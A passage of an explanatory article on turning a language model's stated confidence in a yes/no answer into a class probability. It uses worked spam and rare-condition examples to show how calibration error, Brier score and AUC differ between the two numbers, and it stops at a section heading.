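# Converting a language model's confidence in its answer into a class probability

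## The two numbers a language model can report about a yes/no question

A language model takes a piece of text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Many people now use these models as classifiers, giving them an email, a product review or a medical abstract and asking which of two labels fits. Often they also want a probability, so that they can sort cases, set a threshold, or send the doubtful ones to a person.

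A spam filter can prompt a language model for either of two numbers. If it requests an answer and the model's confidence in that answer, the reply might be "no, 95% sure". If it requests the probability that the email is spam, the same belief would be reported as "5%". If the filter stores only the 0.95 and treats it as the probability of spam, it will delete an email that the model classified as legitimate.

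Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, use separate symbols for the two numbers. The positive class, here spam, is the label whose probability is wanted. It is coded 1, and the other label is coded 0. The chosen answer, ŷ, is the label that the model outputs. The answer confidence, c, is the reported probability that this answer is correct. The class probability, s, is the probability of the positive class, whichever answer the model chose. If the model answers "yes", s = c, and if it answers "no", s = 1 − c. For example, a confident "no" with c = 0.95 gives s = 0.05, while a hesitant "yes" with c = 0.55 gives s = 0.55.

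Either number can come from one call to the model, which makes it a single-shot estimate, or from pooling the replies to several calls, which costs more. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) compare these costs with that of asking for a label alone in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*. Asking once for a label and a written confidence cost 1.7 times as much, and asking four times and averaging the confidences cost 6.8 times as much.

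### Where the numbers come from

Language models work on tokens, which are short pieces of text: a word, part of a word, a digit. At each step the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

P(token k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The software then picks a token, often the likeliest, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An answer several tokens long has a probability too, the product of the probabilities at each step. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, wrote it this way, with X for the question and Y for the answer:

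P(Y | X) = Πᵢ P(yᵢ | X, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Suppose that after the spam question the model assigns 0.90 to "No", 0.05 to "Yes" and the remaining 0.05 to other openings such as "This" or "Based". The 0.90 and the 0.05 for "Yes" are token probabilities. The model always computes them, but a customer sees them only if the company running the model provides them.

A verbalized number is one the model writes out as text, such as "95%". The "9" and the "5" are tokens, and the model had a probability for every other digit it could have written in their place. Nothing forces the written figure to match the token probability of "No", so the two can differ for the same email. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, looked for the origin of the written figure inside several open models, chiefly Google's Gemma 3 27B. They found an internal signal, present just after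 the answer, that accounted for much of the variation in written confidence that the answer's token probabilities left unexplained. The written number therefore seems to be more than a readout of the token probabilities.

### Calibration and ranking

A probability is calibrated if it matches the frequency of what it describes. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. In symbols, with y for the true label,

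P(ŷ = y | c = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

The same requirement can be applied to the class probability: among emails with s = 0.05, one in twenty should be spam. A model can meet this requirement for its confidence in its answer but not for the class probability. Ranking is a separate property, and a class probability ranks well if spam tends to get higher values than legitimate mail, whatever the values are.

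A model can be well calibrated without being able to rank examples by class, and vice versa. Suppose 50 of 1,000 emails are spam. Model A answers "no" with 95% confidence every time. It is right on 950 emails, so its confidence is exactly calibrated, and so is the 5% class probability. But every email gets the same probability, so these probabilities can't help find the spam. Model B also answers "no" every time, but with 70% confidence when the email is spam and 80% when it is legitimate. Its class probabilities are therefore 30% for spam and 20% for legitimate emails. These are poorly calibrated, but sorting the emails from highest to lowest probability puts all the spam at the top.

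Researchers summarize these properties with a few standard scores. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into bins by stated probability and averages the gap between what the model stated and what happened:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |fₘ − pₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m, N the total, pₘ the average stated probability in the bin and fₘ the observed frequency. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each stated probability pᵢ and its outcome oᵢ, which is 1 or 0:

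Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower is better for both. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen case of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen case of another kind, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. Any reported AUC has to name the two kinds, which are normally positive and negative cases for a class probability, and correct and incorrect answers for an answer confidence.

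| | Model A: always "no, 95%" | Model B: "no, 70%" for spam, "no, 80%" for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| ECE of s | 0 | 0.225 |
| Brier score of s | 0.0475 | 0.0625 |
| AUC of s, spam against legitimate | 0.5 | 1 |

Model A has the better ECE because ECE ignores ranking. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives a more extreme example, in which a system that guesses at random between two labels and always reports 50% has a perfect ECE. Model A's better Brier score is more surprising, since the Brier score does reward a model for telling cases apart. But it adds this to calibration in a single sum, and here Model B's poor calibration outweighs its perfect ranking. Model B is still the more useful model. A few labelled emails would show that its "30%" means spam and its "20%" means legitimate, whereas Model A reports the same number for every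 email, so no adjustment to that number could separate spam from legitimate email.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

How far to trust a token probability depends partly on how the developer trained the model. Developers first train a base model to predict each next token in a very large body of text. The penalty at each step is −log P(the token that actually came next). Guo and colleagues note that a penalty of this form is lowest on average only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Developers then train the model further on instructions with good responses, and commonly also with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the responses that people prefer. This produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chat. According to Tian and colleagues, the second stage could make token probabilities less reliable because the reward pushes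 probability towards the most preferred answer, with no pressure to match how often each answer is right.

Even before RLHF became common, Jiang and colleagues found that T5, BART and GPT-2, language models from 2019 and 2020, were badly calibrated on question answering, with many probabilities close to 0 or 1. Two years later, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reported good calibration when a model chose among listed options, and calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. That finding has held up fairly well for base models. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately, including models with a billion parameters or fewer. On mathematics problems, they lost that calibration when they reasoned step by step before answering.

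Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the effect of the second stage of training. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models, two each from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. They computed ECE from the token probabilities of all four options, A to D. Average ECE across the six models was about 0.06 for the base versions and 0.19 for the instruction-tuned ones, rising to 0.22 when the prompt also used the chat format. The tuning alone raised accuracy by nearly four percentage points.

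Individual models vary widely around the average. Tuning raised the figure for Llama 3.1 70B from 0.057 to 0.080, which many users could accept, but raised it for Gemma 3 4B from 0.062 to 0.384. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and with differences this large, guessing the figure for a newer model without measuring it would be rash. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) partly blames incentives. Most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so developers who train for benchmark accuracy reward confident guesses.

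### Why there are two numbers at all

The class probability comes from statistics. A conventional classifier, such as a logistic regression trained on labelled emails, outputs a probability for every class on a list its designer fixed in advance. Its confidence in the predicted class is the largest of these probabilities. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, point out that this fixed list made confidence easy to extract before language models. The list also made the choice between reporting confidence and class probability nearly a matter of convenience. Guo and colleagues used both in one paper. Their definitions pair each predicted class with its probability of being correct, but for two-class problems their network outputs only the probability of the positive class, and they note the switch in a footnote.

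In question answering, nobody can list every possible reply to "Who invented the paper clip?" and assign each a probability, but one can estimate how likely a given reply is to be right. This idea is older than large language models. In 2002, the question-answering track at TREC, a series of evaluation workshops, required each system to give exactly one response to each of 500 questions and to order the questions from most to least confident. *Evaluating the Evaluation* (Voorhees, 2003) explains that the track did this because a wrong answer is much worse than "don't know" in many applications. The scoring rule averaged the share of correct responses among the first one, the first two, and so on down the list. One system with 54.2% of its answers right outscored another with 58.0% because it had put its correct answers nearer the top.

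A further difficulty with language models is that their token probabilities attach to particular wordings, and a true claim usually has many. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, about a character who has practised for months for a driving test, the model gave the listed answer, "devoted", a probability of 0.04 and the paraphrase "dedicated" 0.94. To avoid this problem, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, proposed having the model write down its confidence in the claim itself, and called the result "verbalized probability". They trained GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, on about 10,000 arithmetic questions, mostly addition and subtraction, each paired with GPT-3's own answer and its success rate on questions of that type. They then tested it on different questions.

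On questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime below 208, the written confidence did better than the probability of the answer's tokens, with a Brier score of 0.220 against 0.374. On multiplication and division, where each question had a single right answer, the token probability did better, with 0.104 against 0.155. This fits the motive for the method, though two test sets are limited evidence.

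Tian and colleagues tested chat models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, without the special training. They asked trivia, science and common-misconception questions and requested a guess and the probability that it was correct. On the trivia questions, GPT-4's written probability had an ECE of 0.024, compared with 0.078 for a probability that they estimated from ten repeated answers. (Their ECE squares the gaps, and their "AUC" is the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered, so neither is directly comparable with the scores defined above.) Later work has not settled which source is better calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists studies that reached opposite conclusions and shows that the better-calibrated source can change with the method of measurement, even when the answers stay the same.

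All of this concerned open questions, where it is natural to ask for confidence in the answer. People probably extended the practice to classification because it was convenient. When people classify by prompting, "Is this email spam?" has the same form as a trivia question. *The Natural Language Decathlon* (2018) had already recast sentiment analysis and eight other tasks as question answering so that a single model could handle them all. A prompt that ends "and how confident are you in your answer?" works on such a task without change.

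There were also practical reasons to use answer confidence. A prompted model returns text, which, as Merdjanovska and colleagues observe, does not map directly to class probabilities as a conventional classifier's output does. Reading the token probabilities would help, but many commercial services do not return them; seven of the nine models that Sun and colleagues tested came without them. Answer confidence is also what people want for selective prediction, a common use in which a system accepts the model's answer when confidence is high and passes the other cases to a person. Such a system can treat a confident "no" exactly like a confident "yes".

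Confidence in the chosen answer is the wrong number to use when a task needs a class probability. Sun and colleagues argue that language models' reputation for unreliable confidence comes partly from studies that scored it in such cases. A spam filter chooses between two fixed labels, so the confidence in its answer determines the class probability, as long as the chosen label is recorded too.

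## Converting confidence in the chosen answer into a class probability

The conversion rule, s = c for a "yes" and s = 1 − c for a "no", can be reversed if the answer is known, giving c = s for a "yes" and c = 1 − s for a "no". A program that kept only s can still compute the folded confidence, q = max(s, 1 − s), which is the confidence in the more probable label under s. This equals c whenever c was at least 0.5.

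Suppose a model replies to "Is this email spam?" for five emails:

| Email | Reply | True label | Answer | c | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes, 95% | spam | right | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| B | yes, 55% | spam | right | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| C | no, 60% | legitimate | right | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| D | no, 95% | legitimate | right | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| E | no, 60% | spam | wrong | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The model labeled one of A and D spam and the other legitimate, with the same high confidence in both. Converting that confidence into a class probability moves them to opposite ends of the scale. Conversion cannot separate C and E, because the model gave identical replies for both.

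### When the rule applies

Subtracting the model's confidence in one label from 1 gives the probability of the other, because exactly one of the two labels is true. If "no" has a 60% chance of being right, "yes" has a 40% chance.

This conversion fails with three labels. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, used pairs of sentences labelled entailment, neutral or contradiction, according to whether the second sentence follows from the first, is left open by it, or conflicts with it. Suppose a model answers "neutral, 60%". Entailment and contradiction share the remaining 0.40, so the probability of entailment could be anything from 0 to 0.40. It could be 0.38 for one pair and 0.02 for another, and the stated confidence can't distinguish them. One remedy is to request a probability for every label. Another is to merge labels until two remain, as Sun and colleagues did with data of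 this kind by making "non-entailment" the positive class. The labels have to be merged before the model is asked, because a reply of "neutral, 60%" to the three-label question shows only that non-entailment has a probability of at least 0.60.

Even with two labels, the model never output 1 − c, and it might have given a different number if asked for the probability of the other label. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) describes a test that requests the probability of a claim and, separately, that of its exhaustive alternative, then checks whether the two sum to one. Passing the test is not evidence of calibration, because estimates of 90% and 10% sum to one even if the event happens half the time.

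Li and colleagues ran a similar test on Qwen3.8-27B, a recent open model, with 480 pairs of questions of the form "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?" The sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by an average of 0.122 for written probabilities and 0.293 for token probabilities. In 57 pairs, the written probabilities for a statement and its negation fell on the same side of 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 would accept both or reject both. Trouble with the word "not" may explain some of this, but probably not all, because the token probabilities for the complement were also too low when the question named the two other labels instead of using "not". The size of the error depends on the model. Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities, had an average error of only 0.064, and Li and colleagues cite a comparison in which GPT-5 was almost exact.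 Conversion makes the two class probabilities sum to 1, whatever probability the model would have given for the other label.

The rule also assumes that the confidence is the probability that the chosen label is correct. An ambiguous prompt can break this assumption, and sometimes the replies show it. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* (Haupt, Weiß and colleagues, 2026) asked three models from 2024 whether X-rays of children's wrists showed a fracture, and how confident they were from 0 to 100. GPT-4o gave high numbers with most of its "yes" answers and low numbers with most of its "no" answers. It would be odd for a model to have low confidence in nearly every "no" it gives. The number was probably the chance of a fracture, so "no, 10" meant about a 10% chance. The rule would convert that reply into a 90% chance of a fracture.

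Haupt and colleagues converted the confidence scores into class probabilities. The AUC for separating images with and without a fracture was 0.493 for GPT-4o, 0.488 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.518 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, all close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Using GPT-4o's unconverted scores would hardly have improved its AUC, because its answers were right for only 49.9% of patients and the scores mostly gave the same information as the answers.

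A refusal has no chosen label, so there is nothing to convert. Several prompts in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (2024) invite refusals by telling the model to write "NO ANSWER" if it cannot provide an answer. Recording a refusal as s = 0.5 would falsely imply that the model judged both labels equally likely. Dropping refusals avoids this, but then any score covers only the cases the model answered, which may well be the easier ones, so it helps to report the number of refusals.

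### Confidence below one half

In a question with many options, the best guess can have a probability below 0.5. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* includes multiple-choice guesses with confidences of 0.47 and 0.24. With two labels, however, a confidence below 0.5 contradicts the model's answer, because it means that the other label is more probable. For example, "No, 30%" converts to s = 0.70, which favours "yes". Such replies were rare for Sun and colleagues, whose models gave a confidence of at least 0.5 in over 97% of cases. For the rest, they computed error rates from the class probability instead of the stated label.

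Overruling the label is reasonable only if the number is confidence in the answer. The number could instead be a class probability, as it probably was for GPT-4o, or the model may be choosing its label by a threshold other than one half. In *Predictive accuracy of a general-purpose artificial intelligence model for cut-out*, ChatGPT predicted whether the implant fixing a patient's hip fracture would fail, giving a yes/no answer and a probability of failure. It answered "yes" as if its threshold were somewhere around 25–35%. A low threshold can be sensible when missing a failure is worse than a false alarm, but there is no evidence that ChatGPT used one for that reason.

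The percentage in a model's reply could mean its confidence in its answer or the probability of "yes". These readings can differ only when the answer is "no". For "yes, 30%", both give a class probability of s = 0.30. For "no, 30%", the first gives s = 0.70 and the second gives s = 0.30. If a model often replies "no" with a low percentage, a few dozen labelled examples should show which reading is right.

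### Three AUCs from the same five replies

Three of the five emails are spam (A, B, E) and two are legitimate (C, D), so the AUC is computed over six pairs of one spam and one legitimate email. If a program uses raw confidence as its spam score, A scores higher than C and ties with D, E ties with C, and the legitimate email scores higher in the other three pairs. With ties counting half, the AUC is 2/6, or 0.33, which is worse than random guessing even though the model classified four of the five emails correctly.

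After conversion, the spam email has the higher spam probability in five of the six pairs and ties in the sixth (E against C), so the AUC is 5.5/6, or 0.92. The answers alone, scored as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", would already give 0.83, and the confidences add the rest.

The AUC of 0.33 measures how well the model's confidence in its answer, whether "yes" or "no", identifies spam, which is rarely useful to know. If a model always answers "yes", the raw and converted scores are identical, but if it always answers "no", the raw scores rank the emails in reverse. Model B always answered "no" and ranked the spam perfectly after conversion, so its AUC before conversion would be 0. When a model gives a mixture of answers, the AUC before conversion can take any value, and it is 0.5 if confidence is distributed the same way for spam and legitimate mail.

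We can also use confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. A, B, C and D are right and E is wrong, so there are four pairs of one right and one wrong answer. A and D have higher confidence than E, C ties, and B has lower. Counting the tie as half, the AUC is 2.5/4, or 0.625. The calculation uses the true labels only to determine whether each answer was right, so the AUC would be the same if "spam" and "legitimate" swapped names throughout.

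Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, report both kinds of AUC. They asked models whether a word in an earlier exchange had come from the user or from the model itself, and to rate their confidence from 1 to 6. For the class AUC, which they call Type 1, they multiplied the confidence by +1 if the model answered "internal" and by −1 if it answered "external". This signed score ranks cases in the same order as s, as long as no confidence is below one half. For the correctness AUC, or Type 2, they used the raw rating.

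One kind of discrimination can improve while the other worsens. In one condition, telling Llama 3.3 70B after each answer whether it had been right improved how well it distinguished the two sources. But its correctness AUC fell to 0.34, meaning that its wrong answers tended to carry higher confidence than its right ones. Ranjan and colleagues attribute this to a difference in confidence between the two sources. Among words from the user, confidence had become a better guide to correctness.

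Correctness AUC is undefined for a model that makes no errors, because there are no wrong answers to compare with the right ones. This happened to one model in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), on 108 forced-choice questions where GPT-5 scored 0.919. On a yes/no task, a model that makes no errors and whose confidence is always above 0.5 would have a class AUC of 1.

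As with class probabilities, perfect ranking doesn't imply calibration. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) gives the example of someone who reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. A correctness AUC pooled across subjects can also hide large differences between them. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), which covers 33 frontier models on 1,500 multiple-choice questions, one model had an AUC of 0.712 overall, but 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485, about chance, on natural science.

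Published results sometimes include one metric for q and another for s. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026), on predicting whether a user will like an item, reports an ECE for the model's confidence in its more probable label (q) and an AUC for separating likes from dislikes (s). Both metrics are legitimate, but they should not be read as describing the same number.

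### What conversion leaves unchanged

The Brier score and log loss are the same before and after conversion, provided that each number is scored against its own outcome. For c the outcome is whether the answer was right (1) or wrong (0). For s it is whether the case was positive (1) or negative (0). Log loss is the average of −log of the probability given to what actually happened. There are four cases to check:

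| Answer | True label | Error of c | Error of s | Probability given to the truth, by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | positive | c − 1 | c − 1 | c |
| yes | negative | c − 0 | c − 0 | 1 − c |
| no | negative | c − 1 | (1 − c) − 0 = −(c − 1) | c |
| no | positive | c − 0 | (1 − c) − 1 = −c | 1 − c |

In every row, the two errors are equal or differ only in sign, so their squares and the Brier scores match. The last column shows that the log losses match too. Both results hold for any confidence between 0 and 1, including values below 0.5.

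For the five emails, the squared errors are 0.0025, 0.2025, 0.16, 0.0025 and 0.36, which give a Brier score of 0.1455. The log loss is 0.426 (with natural logarithms). Both scores are the same whether confidence is scored against correctness or the class probability is scored against the class label. Scoring the raw confidence against the class label is incorrect. It gives a Brier score of 0.3255 and a log loss of 1.014, and more than half of each total comes from email D, where a correct "no" with 95% confidence is treated as a 95% probability of spam.

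Published Brier scores also come on two scales. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) sums the squared errors over all the answer options, so its score runs from 0 to 2. With two labels, this score is twice the single-number version, because the errors on the two labels have the same size. The five emails would score 0.291 on this scale.

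Conversion can change ECE, though it leaves the Brier score unchanged. The Brier score adds up one error per case, whereas ECE averages the cases in each bin before measuring a gap, and conversion changes which cases share a bin. With two bins, one for values below 0.5 and one for the rest, all five confidences fall in the upper bin. Their average is 0.73 and their accuracy is 0.80, so the ECE of c is 0.07. After conversion, A and B are in the upper bin, with an average class probability of 0.75, and both are spam. C, D and E are in the lower bin, with an average of 0.28, and one of the three is spam. The ECE of s is therefore 0.13. With ten equal bins, the ECE of both c and s is 0.15 if values on a boundary go into the higher bin. If they go into the lower bin, the ECE is 0.07 for c and 0.15 for s. Using only five cases exaggerates the effect, but models that write round numbers put many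 cases on bin boundaries.

### Does a missing conversion explain unreliable confidence?

Sun and colleagues recommend always converting. For ranking by class, they are right that confusing confidence in the chosen answer with class probability can make the confidence look less useful than it is. The same replies scored 0.33 and 0.92 above, and anyone who saw only the 0.33 would conclude that the model's confidence was worthless. A Brier score or ECE computed from raw confidence against class labels can mislead in the same way.

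Sun and colleagues did not measure how much of the bad reputation comes from this mistake. They converted all their confidences, whether from single replies or paraphrased prompts, and reported no unconverted scores for comparison. Their results show that converted confidence often ranks cases well, but they can't show how much the conversion contributed.

Sun and colleagues cite two earlier works as evaluating confidence in the chosen answer, and neither needed to convert it into a class probability. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) told models from GPT-3 to GPT-4 that confidence "indicates how likely you think your answer is true", then scored it against whether the answer was true. Their AUC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On grade-school arithmetic problems, the models mostly reported 80% to 100% confidence,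 and accuracy at each level was much lower. These problems have no positive class for which to calculate a probability. The same is true of the free-form answers that Tian and colleagues judged right or wrong. Sun and colleagues accept this kind of scoring for uncertainty about an answer, and object to it only where the task needs a class probability.

Conversion makes almost no difference for selective prediction. In over 97% of Sun and colleagues' cases, the class probability q equals the confidence c, so ranking those answers for acceptance uses the same number with or without conversion.

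Conversion also cannot remove overconfidence. If a model answers "no" with 95% confidence and is right 70% of the time, conversion assigns a 5% probability to the positive class in cases that are positive 30% of the time. The error is 25 percentage points both before and after conversion. In Sun and colleagues' results, Llama 3.1 8B still had an ECE of 0.174 after conversion on one of the three datasets.

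Answer confidence has also performed poorly in tests that did not convert it into a class probability. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared Qwen3-32B's written confidence with whether its answers were right on four classification datasets, some with more than two labels. The confidence had an ECE of 0.235, slightly worse than the 0.223 they got from random values. It did somewhat separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.661 against 0.482 for the random values. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, a test on recordings from possible heart attacks, Gemini's average confidence was 93.9% when its diagnosis was right and 92.7% when it was wrong. Its Brier score was 0.400, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time.

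*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* tested how well confidence predicts whether a model's answer is correct on American medical exam questions. The AUC for stated confidence ranged from 0.51 for Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, to 0.70 for GPT-4o. The probability of the answer token did much better, at 0.71 and 0.87 for the same two models. Both measures were used to predict whether the answer was right, so stated confidence did worse because it was a weaker predictor, not because it hadn't been converted into a class probability.

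## Why calibrated answers do not guarantee calibrated class probabilities

Suppose that 95% of the answers a model gives with 95% confidence are right. The class probabilities converted from those answers can still be badly wrong, because the 95% is an average over "yes" and "no" answers. "Yes" might be right 60% of the time and "no" 97% of the time, which still averages to about 95% if the model answers "no" far more often than "yes".

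### Three kinds of calibration

Whether this can happen depends on which kind of calibration the model has. Each of the following must hold for every value of p that occurs:

- **Confidence calibration:** P(y = ŷ | c = p) = p, with both answers counted together.
- **Top-label calibration:** P(y = ŷ | ŷ = k, c = p) = p, for k = 0 and for k = 1. "Yes, 95%" is right 95% of the time, and so, counted separately, is "no, 95%".
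- **Class calibration:** P(y = 1 | s = p) = p. Of the cases with a class probability of 0.95, 95% are positive.

The names vary between papers, so it is safer to go by a paper's formula than by the name it uses. "Top-label calibration" in this sense comes from Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*. But Gruber and Bach (2024), in *Optimizing Estimators of Squared Calibration Errors in Classification*, use "top-label confidence calibration" for the pooled kind, which they describe as the most common in recent literature.

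With two labels, top-label calibration implies class calibration. A class probability of 0.30 can come from "yes, 30%" or "no, 70%". If the model is top-label calibrated, 30% of the "yes, 30%" answers are correct, so 30% of those cases are positive. Likewise, 70% of the "no, 70%" answers are correct, so 30% of those cases are positive. Any mixture of the two groups is therefore also 30% positive, and the same argument works for every other class probability.

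Calibrated class probabilities do not guarantee calibrated answers either, because "yes, 30%" and "no, 70%" both convert to a 30% probability of the positive class. Suppose the two replies are equally common, and that 50% of the "yes, 30%" cases are positive but only 10% of the "no, 70%" cases are. Together, 30% of the cases are positive, so the class probability is calibrated. But both confidences are wrong, since the "yes" answers are correct 50% of the time and the "no" answers 90% of the time.

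If every confidence exceeds 0.5, a "yes" and a "no" can never convert to the same class probability s. Any s above 0.5 comes from a "yes" and any s below 0.5 from a "no", so s determines both the answer and the confidence. Class calibration and top-label calibration are then the same requirement. Models seldom report confidence below 0.5, so in practice the difference matters mainly for replies of exactly 50%, where "yes" and "no" both convert to 0.5.

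When every confidence exceeds 0.5, class calibration implies confidence calibration. The answers given at 95% confidence consist of "yes" cases with s = 0.95, of which 95% are positive, and "no" cases with s = 0.05, of which 95% are negative. Both groups are right 95% of the time, so their combined accuracy is also 95%. Confidence calibration doesn't imply class calibration, because it constrains only the combined accuracy.

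### A rare-class example

Suppose a model screens 1,000 cases for a rare condition and reports 95% confidence every time.

| Reply | Cases | Right | Share right | s | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, 95% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0.95 | 60% |
| no, 95% | 950 | 920 | 96.8% | 0.05 | 3.2% |
| Both | 1,000 | 950 | 95% | | 6% |

The model gives every answer 95% confidence and is right on exactly 95% of cases, so its confidence ECE is 0. But only 60% of the 50 cases it flags as positive are actually positive, even though each is assigned a class probability of 0.95. Someone who treated all 50 would expect two or three mistakes but make 20.

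The ECE of the class probability is

(50/1,000) · |0.60 − 0.95| + (950/1,000) · |0.032 − 0.05| ≈ 0.0175 + 0.0175 = 0.035.

This also looks small because ECE weights each gap by the number of cases. The model flagged only one case in twenty, so an error of 35 percentage points adds less than 0.02. A single ECE is therefore a poor guide to a rare class, even when it is computed from the right probability, and the gap among flagged cases has to be reported separately.

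High accuracy also limits the confidence ECE of an overconfident classifier. *Class-wise and reduced calibration methods* (Panchenko, Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado, 2022) proves that if a classifier is overconfident throughout, its confidence ECE can't exceed its error rate. If such a classifier is right 95% of the time, its confidence ECE is at most 0.05. When only 6% of cases are positive, a model can reach 94% accuracy by always answering "no".

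Comparing the sum of the class probabilities with the number of positive cases is a simpler check, and it does reveal the problem here. The probabilities for the 1,000 cases add up to 50 × 0.95 + 950 × 0.05 = 95 expected positive cases, but there are only 60. If the class probabilities were calibrated, the two totals would differ only by chance.

### How pooling hides the error

Consider one confidence bin containing n₁ cases answered "yes" and n₀ answered "no", out of N cases in all. Let g₁ be the share of the "yes" answers that are right minus their average confidence, and let g₀ be the same difference for the "no" answers. A negative value means overconfidence. Confidence ECE combines the two answers before taking the absolute value, so the bin contributes

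|n₁g₁ + n₀g₀| / N.

For the class probability, the "yes" cases have the same gap, g₁. For the "no" cases, conversion subtracts both the share right and the average confidence from 1, so the gap becomes −g₀, which has the same size. The two answers now fall into separate bins, and together they contribute

(n₁|g₁| + n₀|g₀|) / N.

The confidence ECE is never larger than the class ECE because, by the triangle inequality, the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. The two are equal if, within each bin, both answers err in the same direction or at least one has no error. In the rare-class example, n₁g₁ = 50 × (−0.35) = −17.5 and n₀g₀ = 950 × 0.0184 = +17.5, so the errors cancel completely.

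Pooling the two answers thus hides error only if one is overconfident and the other underconfident. We should expect this pattern from a model that leans towards one label. If a model overstates the probability of "yes" by ten points in every case, its "yes" answers are ten points overconfident and its "no" answers are ten points underconfident. If it also gives the two answers equally often at each level of confidence, its confidence ECE is 0 but its class ECE is 0.10.

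*V-ECE* (2026) proposes reporting overconfidence and underconfidence as separate totals, which add up to the calibration error. For the rare-class example, each total would be 0.0175. A researcher who saw both would know that the zero came from cancellation.

The inequality depends on mirrored bins, meaning that the confidence bin from 0.9 to 1 has to match the class bins from 0.9 to 1 and from 0 to 0.1. Values on a bin boundary can break this match, as they did for the five emails, and so can an odd number of bins. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) uses 15 equal bins, which is harmless for confidence alone. If someone used the same bins for a class probability, the middle one would run from 0.467 to 0.533 and contain both "yes, 52%" and "no, 52%". Suppose these replies are equally common and each kind is right 42% of the time. The confidence is ten points too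 high, but the average class probability in the bin is 0.50 and half the cases are positive, so the class ECE is 0. Separating the cases by answer before binning their confidence avoids both problems.

### The argument for splitting by answer

Gupta and Ramdas argue for top-label calibration with an example of two equally common kinds of patient. A model diagnoses one kind with disease 1 and the other with disease 2, always with confidence 0.6. Only 20% of the patients diagnosed with disease 1 have it, but everyone diagnosed with disease 2 does. Overall, 60% of the diagnoses are right, so the confidence ECE is 0. But the confidence is 40 points too high for disease 1 and 40 points too low for disease 2, so the top-label ECE is 0.4.

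A patient who is told "disease 1, 60%" wants to know how many people who were told the same thing have disease 1. Confidence calibration only guarantees that, among people who were told "60%" for any disease, 60% have the disease named. Gupta and Ramdas conclude that calibration should account for everything the model reports. The model always reports a label with its confidence, and they see no justification for ignoring the label.

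Top-label calibration makes the model's confidence reliable for someone who knows only its reply. This guarantee is modest, though stronger than that of confidence calibration. A doctor also knows the patient's age and history, and a 60% that is right on average for disease 1 could still be wrong for children.

Gupta and Ramdas were writing about three or more classes. For two classes, they start from the older definition of calibration, which is class calibration, so a two-label classifier that reports s meets their requirement whenever it is calibrated in that sense. The problem arises when someone asks for confidence in the chosen answer and then checks its calibration with both answers pooled.

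Gupta and Ramdas also measured the difference in four image-recognition networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The top-label ECE was often two to three times the confidence ECE, depending on the network and the number of bins. In ResNet-50, predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6 had an average confidence of 0.545, and their overall accuracy was nearly the same. But among these predictions, accuracy was about 20% when the network predicted one class and about 90% when it predicted another.

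Some of the measured difference is probably noise. About 92% of ResNet-50's predictions on the 10,000 test images had confidence of at least 0.9. That leaves some 800 images for the other bins, or about ten for each combination of bin and class. In a group of ten, chance can easily move the accuracy by more than ten points, and ECE counts deviations in either direction as error. This could add roughly 0.01 to the top-label ECE, which was 0.025 for ResNet-50. The gap between 20% and 90% is harder to dismiss as noise, but a ratio of two or three between errors this small calls for some caution.

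### When the pooled measure is enough

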